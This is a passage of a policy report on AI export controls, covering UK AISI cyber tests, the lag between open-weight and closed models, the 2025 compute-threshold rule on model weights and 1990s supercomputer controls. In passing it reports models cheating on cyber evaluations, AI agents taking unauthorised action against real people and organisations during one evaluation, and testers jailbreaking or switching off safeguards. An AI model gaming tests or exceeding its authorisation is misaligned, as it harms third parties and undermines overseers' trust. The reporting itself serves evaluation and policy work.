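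The network test also doesn't measure the safeguards on Fable 5. UK AISI tests safeguards separately. In December 2025 its parent department, DSIT, described some of that work in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

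### How far behind open-weight models are in cyber

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Testers gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 of the short tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for the earlier closed model that did about as well. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already below the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag there was more than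 seven months. The published range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause would matter to an attacker with trained staff, who could take over the planning.

The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the two Opus models. Low prices allow more attempts, but extra attempts help only on tasks the model sometimes completes. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by retrying a few times. They made no special effort to improve either open model's performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

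The institute warned that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An early sign came later in July, when UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had taken over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had released the model a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The April Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.58). Kimi K3 reached an average of 17 steps and Mythos Preview 22, which suggests that Kimi K3 was weaker.

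### Zero Energy

In 2026, UK AISI built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has no planted route to the goal, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

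On December 1 the institute announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public less than two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. A small sample is enough to distinguish Sol from the newer models. Even if Sol had only two attempts, a split of 12 of 12 against 0 of 2 would occur by chance about once in 90 times.

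Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, as an adversary would hope to do. The article adds that nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and the network was much smaller and tidier than a real company's. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords.

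The institute regards the results as a minimum, because the models could also have achieved more with better software around them, a bigger budget or human guidance.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If they trail GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, by the four to seven months UK AISI gives, they would reach it between January and April. An export control on the Astra models would then protect only the few months of advantage that remain, which is less time than UK AISI spent building the test.

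### What the tests leave unanswered

UK AISI's published tests are most useful for showing what a model can do without its safeguards and how quickly downloadable models are catching up. Like CAISI's tests, they can't reveal a foreign laboratory's unreleased models. They also don't show whom a hostile intelligence service intends to attack, or whether it has the people and equipment to use a model well. Officials have to get that information from the intelligence agencies.

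The network tests measure a model working alone, but a state hacking unit would give it to specialists, so their ability to use it matters. Help Net Security notes that the institute did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Without that measurement, officials can't work out how much a trained unit would gain. UK AISI has come closer to measuring this in biology, where DSIT says the institute found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do.

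High scores also need checking, because a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the test without having the skill the test was meant to measure. Someone has to read the records of what the model did. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The tests can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack in that incident, and described security changes to its evaluations. A government that wants to run its own tests on such models needs people who can write the tests and facilities that can contain the models.

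### How the findings reach decision-makers

UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and DSIT says its main report on AI trends is not meant to recommend policy. Its influence in Britain comes through people and other agencies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025, according to Transformer.

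The NCSC turns the test results into advice. On the Zero Energy result, it told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also advised them to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't maintain them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Advice like the NCSC's doesn't require judging incremental risk, because a company should repair the same flaws whether the attacker uses an American or a Chinese model.

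UK AISI's closest partner in the United States is CAISI. The two agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year, they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models' release. Joint results, such as those on Kimi K3, can reach BIS through CAISI.

Developers also use the institute's work. Transformer noted that their published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. But there is no public sign that American officials used the institute's results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when they issued or withdrew the June order.

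UK AISI can test unreleased American models only if the developers agree. In September, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

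Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, before OpenAI released the model, which is consistent with that report.

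The institute can download Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone, so it can keep measuring that part of an adversary's baseline whatever Washington decides. But to compare an unreleased American model with those models, it needs the developer's cooperation and, in practice, Washington's tolerance.

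## The 2024 report on open weights and the 2025 rule on model weights

In 2024, when the Commerce Department first had to judge what open-weight models add to the risks of AI, it had almost none of the measurements that CAISI and UK AISI have published since. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and the internet, to report on the subject. NTIA asked for public comments in February and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July.

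According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's "marginal risk analysis" covered only the risks that come from making a model's weights (its trained parameters) public. The "touchstone" of the analysis, in NTIA's words, was the choice between policies specific to open models and policies for AI risks in general. For example, if an open model and a closed one gave equally useful advice on making a toxin, a ban on open weights would leave the closed model's advice available, while controls on the ingredients would hinder users of both.

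NTIA's approach is close to the framework of Kapoor and colleagues. NTIA measured open models against closed ones and other technology, but an official who wants to control a closed American model has to measure it against the open models that an adversary can download. A finding that open models add little because closed ones are just as capable therefore does not help to justify a control on the closed ones.

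### Why NTIA did not recommend restrictions

NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights for the time being. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's two reasons for uncertainty. First, the evidence was not enough to predict what open models would be able to do or how they would affect society. Second, even with a perfect forecast of performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA admitted that its analysis offered "relatively little insight" into future open models.

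The first difficulty has become smaller since then, because testers can now estimate the lag between open and closed models to within a few months. The second has hardly changed, because no published test measures how much more damage a particular hacking unit could do with the better model.

When evidence is thin, a government still has to decide who bears the burden of proof, and NTIA in effect put it on those who wanted restrictions. That was reasonable in 2024, because open models had clear benefits for research and competition, while most of the feared harms were predictions. The objection is that open release is irreversible, so evidence that arrives afterwards can only inform the decision on the next model. This objection has become stronger as open models have improved.

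NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the evaluation gave it reason to. Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the steps of the evaluation. The government would measure how long capabilities take to pass from the leading closed models to open ones. It would also develop benchmarks and definitions for deciding when to monitor and when to act, and keep enough experts in technology, law, social science and policy to judge the results. Possible actions included restricting access to models.

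The lag measurements now exist, although no single official programme produces them. UK AISI has published one for cyber, and CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models come close to being lag measurements. Epoch AI tracks how quickly frontier capabilities become widely accessible, which is almost exactly what NTIA asked the government to do.

The benchmarks for action are incomplete. The NSA's classified tests set a threshold only for cyber, and according to the leaks, the reviews that follow exempt open models. No published rule specifies a score or a lag at which the government would restrict an open model. Commerce has so far aimed its restrictions at closed models, first in January 2025 and then in June 2026.

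### The rule of January 2025

Less than six months after NTIA's report, the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the department, cited it in support of an exemption in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared a week before Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

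To justify the control, BIS cited intelligence and homeland security assessments from 2024 and wrote that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. Those reasons would suit a capability-based trigger, since none of them involves comparing a new model with what an adversary already has. BIS made that comparison in the exemptions.

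The rule used one measure of a model's strength, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. BIS had determined that this number was "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The test had three parts:

- If the developer had published the weights, the entry did not cover them.
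- If the weights were closed and training had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the entry did not cover them either.
- If training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, the entry covered the closed weights unless the most powerful open model was more powerful still.

Write C for the number of operations used to train the closed model and O for the number used to train the strongest open one. The entry covered the closed model if

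C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ O.

The threshold was therefore 10²⁶ or O, whichever was higher. O was the baseline, and an official only had to compare it with C. Nobody had to test either model on a hacking task or a question about pathogens.

In January 2025 the second condition had no practical effect. *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large models, puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The figure comes from a common rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per training token (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens). A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was already well under the fixed threshold of 10²⁶. The comparison with open models would have mattered only once someone published a model above that threshold.

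From then on, the control would have loosened automatically. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every American closed model trained with fewer operations would have become free to export. The foreign availability procedure in Part 768 would have required a company to apply for the same relief.

However, the baseline, O, included only published models. It left out an adversary's own experts, closed models and other tools, as well as American models that the adversary could reach over the internet. O could therefore be far too low for a military intelligence service.

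### Publication and models built on open weights

The rule exempted published weights. A company would therefore have needed a licence from BIS to send a large closed model to one customer in India, but it could have published the model's weights online without one, making them available to everyone, including the Chinese army.

BIS wrote that exempting open weights was consistent with its general practice, and cited NTIA. A practical argument also supports the exemption. BIS described weights as valuable intellectual property, and a company that publishes its best model gives up much of that value, so the leading developers had little reason to use the exemption to avoid the control. But the exemption relied on commercial interest to prevent a dangerous release, and assumed that open models would remain less capable than the leading closed ones.

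Comparing models by total training operations can also give the wrong result for models built on open weights. Suppose the strongest open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a hospital company trains it further on medical records, using another 10²⁴, and keeps the result private. The new total, 4.01 × 10²⁶, is slightly higher than the open model's, so the company's model would be controlled even though nearly all of its ability is already available online. A formula based on totals therefore needs to allow for further training, but only up to a limit. Otherwise, a developer could start from a small open model, do almost all the training privately, and still avoid control.

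Under the rule, foreign data centres approved by BIS, called validated end users, could not train a controlled model from scratch outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories without BIS's permission. But they could fine-tune one using no more than 25% of the operations in its original training, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is about twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and enough for a developer to change a model a great deal.

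### Licences and access

With some exceptions, exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS said the requirement was this broad because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips, and because stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly.

The licensing policy divided countries into three groups, listed in a table by Gibson Dunn. Officials would presume approval for the 18 allies. They would presume denial for the group made up of Macau, China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and also for the large middle group, which included Israel, Singapore and several NATO members. BIS wrote that reviewers would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the recipient's security and the "performance of the AI model", so they had some room to consider more than the operation count once they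 received an application.

An exception let companies from the United States and the allied countries keep controlled weights in the middle group of countries if they stored them securely. Some of the security conditions, like the threshold, were numerical. For instance, the operator had to restrict an interface to a narrow set of functions if data could leave through it fast enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months. For a 400-gigabyte model, that limit is about 25 kilobytes a second.

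The rule also claimed jurisdiction over closed weights trained abroad, if the training used chips that BIS controlled and passed the threshold. Gibson Dunn's lawyers called the scope "breathtaking" and thought few advanced closed models would fall outside it, but they doubted that BIS could enforce such claims abroad.

The 2025 rule concerned who could hold a model's weights, and BIS stated that it imposed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A foreign hacking group could have kept renting access to a closed American model. The rule would have made it harder to take a copy of the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer watching, which matters most to a state with its own computers and staff. It would not have prevented the bypass of Fable 5, because Anthropic was selling access to the model and kept the weights.

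In the chip provisions, BIS also set quotas for approved data centres in the middle group at a level it thought would keep them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest training clusters. It expected the delay to give officials time to understand the risks of each generation before it spread. The lag was a target BIS had chosen, though, and foreign developers could shorten it by training more efficiently.

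### Two invented models

A closed American model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could face either of two hypothetical markets. In the first, the strongest open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but its developer had poor training data. In the second, the strongest open model took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but its developer used them so well that it performs as well as the closed model. The other figures come from the earlier example of the foreign group that attempts 20 intrusions a month.

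| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, closed model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations, strongest open model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Success rate, closed model | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate, strongest open model | 45% | 60% |
| Result under ECCN 4E091 | free | controlled |
| Intrusions a full control would prevent | 10.5 | 0 |

The formula gives the wrong answer in both cases, since it exempts the model that would help the group and controls the one that would add nothing. Neither error could occur if more training always produced a better model, so the rule's accuracy depended on how closely the amount of training tracked the quality of the model.

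### What the operation count is good for

Counting operations has advantages over testing. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, so they can find out while planning whether they will need a licence. Counting also takes none of the preparation that UK AISI's simulated networks need, and the result does not depend on how hard the testers tried.

It is also hard to argue about. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's training records would have settled whether a control based on such a formula applied. Although the records would not have shown whether the model was dangerous, exporters and officials would at least have known the rule in advance.

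The other side of the comparison is less certain. BIS could have demanded records from American companies, but O might depend on a Chinese developer. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but the file does not show how much text was used to train it, so officials would have to rely on the developer's disclosure or an estimate. If the developer understated the amount by half, O would be calculated at half its true value.

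More training tends to make a model better when the methods stay the same, but methods change quickly. Llama 3.1 405B used all of its 405 billion parameters for each token. Trinity-Large-Thinking, an open model that the American start-up Arcee AI released in 2026, has about the same number of parameters but uses only about 13 billion at a time. The Decoder reports that Arcee built it to compete with Claude Opus on agentic tasks. Arcee says it trained the base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days for about $20 million.

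By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Trinity would have needed about 1,280 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, more than 80 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Even if Arcee had used several times as much text as Meta, Trinity would have remained far below the threshold. Arcee aimed to compete with Opus, but that does not prove it succeeded, so Trinity is stronger evidence for a fall in training costs than for the ability of a cheap model to match the best ones.

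Another drawback of the formula is that it can ignore a strong and efficient open model. Such a model raises the real baseline, because adversaries can download it, but it does not change O. American companies would still have needed licences for closed models that were no better. Conversely, a developer that published a huge but badly trained model would have raised O and freed better closed models from the licence requirement.

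As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold also leaves more capable models uncontrolled. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given level of performance halves each year. A closed model as good as one that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in January 2027 and would be free to export. Gibson Dunn's lawyers expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. That makes sense if the purpose is to control only the frontier, which keeps moving. To keep a particular dangerous ability from an adversary, BIS would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

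Distillation also weakens the link. If a small model was trained on a large model's answers, officials who count only the small model's training miss most of the computation behind its abilities. In forecasting a longer Chinese lag, Ahmed assumes that distillation has helped Chinese developers a good deal, but no measurement yet supports this assumption.

A model can also use more computation after training to get better results from the same weights, by working on a problem for longer, trying several approaches and checking its own results. GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.6 models both did better on cyber tests when testers allowed them more text or more time. Such gains don't change the operation count from training. A well-funded intelligence service can afford much more of this computation than a criminal, so the same weights are more useful to it.

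The count is also the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. This is defensible in a rule on weights, because whoever holds the weights can train the safeguards away. It would be a serious fault in a rule on access to models over the internet, where most of what an attacker can get depends on how well the safeguards work.

A high operation count is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it is poor evidence of what the model adds to an adversary's options, and a low count does not prove that the model adds little. Officials could have used the threshold to decide which models to test first and based licensing decisions on the test results, though they would still have needed another way to notice an unusually capable small model.

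### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS never saw how the formula would work in practice, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The department claimed in its guidance that the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI.

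These objections were mostly about chips and diplomacy. The administration did not base its withdrawal of the rule on a finding that training compute was a bad measure of capability, or that adversaries already had models as good as those the rule covered.

Commerce then worked on a replacement rule for chips. In February 2026 it submitted a draft that would have set different conditions depending on how many chips a buyer wanted, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but he relied on other powers. The entry would have been little use to him because it covered the transfer of weights, and he wanted to stop foreigners from using the models.

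The 2025 controls on model weights formally ended on November 19, 2026, when a rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. Treasury and White House officials directed the new rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it removed ECCN 4E091, along with the claim over models trained abroad and the exception for secure storage.

### What covers model weights now

Holland & Knight's list of the main changes includes no new control on weights. The new rule restricts computing power instead. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

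The limit is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At that rate, 750 H100s would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low and points out that the old rule let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

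Such a low limit gives officials a better chance of catching efficient training runs. A cluster like the one Arcee used, with 2,048 chips newer and faster than the H100, would exceed the limit several times over, even though Trinity's training stayed far below 10²⁶. But the restriction only affects what Chinese companies can train or run on American chips, and does not stop an American company from sending them the weights of a finished model.

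Commerce can control model weights under its general powers. Exporters can usually send unlisted software and technology abroad without a licence, except to embargoed destinations or for users and uses that the regulations forbid, such as military intelligence in China. It is less clear whether those rules treat weights as software or technology now that the list no longer has an entry for them. Commerce can also send a company an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic, but developers have no published formula for predicting whether they will get one.

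## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

The 2025 formula for model weights had a precedent in computer hardware. Throughout the 1990s, the Commerce Department decided which computers needed an export licence by how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials repeatedly had to ask whether foreign weapons laboratories could already buy or build machines as good as the controlled ones. Congress had given them a formal procedure for such questions.

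### The foreign availability procedure

In 1977 Congress told the President not to control exports of products that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 and its 1985 amendments set up a procedure for applying this rule. *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the procedure. The Commerce Department could open a review on its own initiative or in response to a claim that a product was available abroad. Anyone could make such a claim, including licence applicants and trade associations, and so could the government's technical advisory committees.

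Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current rules, a foreign product is comparable in quality only if it resembles the American one in function, performance, technological approach, service life and ease of maintenance. The quantity available is sufficient if it meets the military needs of the country concerned. If a country's weapons laboratories need 50 machines and a foreign factory can sell them only five, the American control still restricts their supply. Read strictly, the requirement for a similar technological approach could mean that a foreign AI model that is just as good at hacking does not count as comparable because it is built differently.

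The 1985 amendments gave Commerce 90 days to rule on a claim from an advisory committee, and Commerce set itself the same limit for other claims. But by July 1987 it had finished only nine of the 35 assessments it had opened, and those nine took 16 months on average. One unfinished case was almost four years old.

Commerce lifted controls after two of the nine reviews, one on saws for cutting wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three it decided that the existing rules did not require a licence, and in four it found no foreign availability. Over the next six months it also lifted some controls on propellers, a kind of machine tool, machines that attach wires to chips, and a chemical. GAO had told Congress in March 1987 that there were very few requests for reviews, and companies said they would not bother with the procedure unless it produced results.

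Gathering evidence was the slowest part of Commerce's assessments of whether a product was available abroad, because the department had few analysts and foreign manufacturers did not readily share technical details. Disagreement with the Defense Department caused further delay. Defense often disputed findings that a product was available abroad, but had never disputed a finding that it was not. The two departments also failed to share evidence. Commerce invited Defense to read the files at Commerce's offices, but Defense wanted photocopies. Until July 1987, Commerce generally didn't tell other agencies when it began an assessment, so it missed what intelligence analysts knew but had not put in their reports.

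In four cases the Defense Department asked the President to keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability. He refused three of these requests, including one on 16-bit microcomputers. By early 1988 both houses of Congress had passed bills to force faster decisions on licence applicants' claims of foreign availability. If Commerce missed the deadline, 120 days in one bill and 180 in the other, the exporter would no longer need a licence. Defense worried that this would release strategic goods from control without a proper analysis.

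The procedure still exists, and an office within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it, according to BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments*. BIS apparently last used it for the plasma etching equipment that Gonzalez and Koren describe; an older BIS page lists no other assessment. BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened that case on September 8, and its *Notice of Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) followed five months later, on February 9. In May 2015 BIS made the equipment eligible for a licence exception for civilian users, according to the Federal Register (2015). This was a smaller step than removing the control, which Gonzalez and Koren describe and which may have come later.

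Commerce expects few more foreign availability claims. The Department of Commerce (2016) mentioned the "small number of claims received", and PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules* reports a more recent estimate of two respondents, each spending about 255 hours on a submission. The rules still cite the Export Administration Act of 1979 as their authority, although the Export Control Reform Act replaced it in 2018.

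### How the thresholds rose

The US government used a different process for the most powerful computers. It set a performance threshold, negotiated it with Japan (the only other major producer), and raised it when manufacturers pushed hard enough. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces the threshold's history up to 1994.

| Date | Threshold for a supercomputer |
|---|---|
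| 1984 | a list of about ten machines; in practice, new computers above 100 Mflops |
| December 1988 (proposed) | 160 Mflops |
| January 1990 (proposed) | 100, 150 or 300 Mflops, mainly depending on the destination |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |

Mflops are millions of calculations per second with decimal numbers. In 1990 the United States and its allies adopted a broader measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), which gives roughly similar values. Exporters could calculate it without running a program on the computer. They used the speed of the computer's processing elements, the length of the numbers those elements handled and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moved inside the machine. But officials could tell little from the result about how well the computer would perform on a particular military task.

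The thresholds were soon out of date. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. By 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip reached 408 Mtops, more than twice the supercomputer threshold of 1991.

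In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single threshold with four tiers of countries, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sets out.

| Tier | Countries | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and others | none |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa and others | above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and others | above 2,000 Mtops for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for everyone |
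| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba and three others | almost complete embargo |

Commerce approved 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Exporters of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military. Government and industry officials told GAO that exporters often lacked the information to do this. Congress partly reversed this change for 1998 by requiring exporters to notify Commerce of every planned sale above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country. The government then had ten days to object.

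### A floor and a ceiling

The main study behind the 1996 rule was *Building on the Basics*, which Commerce and Defense had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman and colleagues argued that a computer control makes sense only if three things are true:

- some important military problems can't be solved properly without a very powerful computer;
- hostile countries have the scientific and military means to work on such problems;
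- governments can effectively control the computers.

From these premises they derived a range for the threshold. The floor is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can get despite the control. If U is the most powerful Western computer that governments can't effectively track, and D is the most powerful one already available in the countries of concern, then

floor = the larger of U and D.

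Each military application also requires a minimum level of computing performance. Export controls can keep an application out of reach only if its minimum is above the floor. The lowest minimum above the floor is the ceiling for the control threshold, because a higher threshold would allow the export of computers powerful enough for that application.

The floor rises over time as ordinary computers improve, while R tends to fall because programmers find more efficient methods. Once the floor passes R, the control can no longer protect that application.

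Goodman and colleagues put the mid-1995 floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, the level of multiprocessor workstations. Manufacturers sold these in large numbers through dealers, and buyers could upgrade them by adding processors. The researchers assumed that the market for a new model took up to two years to mature, after which tracking individual machines was no longer practical. Russian, Chinese and Indian computers were weaker, so the workstations determined the floor.

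Above the floor, the researchers found a group of research and weapons design tasks that started at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would start to bring even the second group within reach by the end of the decade. They concluded that the controls were still viable in the short term but would weaken considerably, and recommended reviewing both limits at least once a year.

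To find R, they interviewed people who ran the programs, asked them to name the smallest computer that would do the job, and looked up its Mtops rating. They also used a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, information from manufacturers and published sources. This was a sensible way to get figures quickly, but it measured what Americans thought they needed. For example, aircraft engineers worked much more efficiently if a calculation finished overnight, but a foreign team with no alternative might wait a week.

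The researchers had only about three months for the study and could not make follow-up visits. They acknowledged that some errors must remain, that good data on military applications often did not exist, and that they had given little attention to networks of linked computers.

### GAO's criticism and the government's reply

GAO reviewed the 1996 decision at a senator's request, after companies had shipped computers to China and Russia without licences. Seventeen of the computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In its September 1998 report, GAO made two main criticisms of the Stanford study.

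It found no empirical evidence that computers below the floor were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had argued that the cost of tracking them was no longer tolerable, but had not calculated it. The limits they gave were also vague. For example, they said tracking becomes difficult at somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines.

GAO also criticised them for describing only American military uses of powerful computers, although their assignment also covered what other countries could do with such machines. Goodman told GAO that the government did not systematically collect data on this. The Defense Department had not done a threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Officials instead assigned countries to tiers by criteria such as their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States.

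The officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 Mtops as the limit for military users in tier 3, well below the level the study had called uncontrollable. A possible defence of the limit is that even a control that can be evaded makes a weapons programme spend more time and money. Goodman and colleagues agreed that such delays have value, but thought they shrank quickly as computer performance fell below that level.

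Better evidence on military use was available within the government. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use such computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce did not obtain it before the decision. Energy completed a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the rule changed, and only because a House committee had asked for one. It found that the value of a faster computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and on how much good data a country had from nuclear tests:

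- China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing.
- India and Pakistan might be able to make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops after their tests in May 1998.
- Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much.
- A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers.

This study comes closer than any other document in the dispute to determining incremental risk. It considered what each adversary already had and found that the same machine would add different amounts to different weapons programmes. GAO's summary of the study gives no estimate of how much sooner China would have a better weapon.

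GAO also assessed foreign availability itself, visiting manufacturers and governments in Europe and Asia, and found few foreign suppliers. Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and only one German company had sold them any computers above 2,000 Mtops. Officials believed that China's own machines reached about 2,500 Mtops, though China claimed 13,000 for the latest. In a companion report, GAO noted that American manufacturers knew of no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3. It concluded that countries such as China could not readily get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources without restrictions.

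Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It said controls should depend on worldwide availability, which included American computers that had already spread through the market. It added that many military tasks ran well enough on ordinary machines, so powerful computers were not a "choke point" for weapons production. GAO asked for the research behind this claim and received none. GAO also pointed out that Commerce had told Congress in March 1998 that controls should be set above foreign availability, and that the Defense Department considered such computers important for modern warfare.

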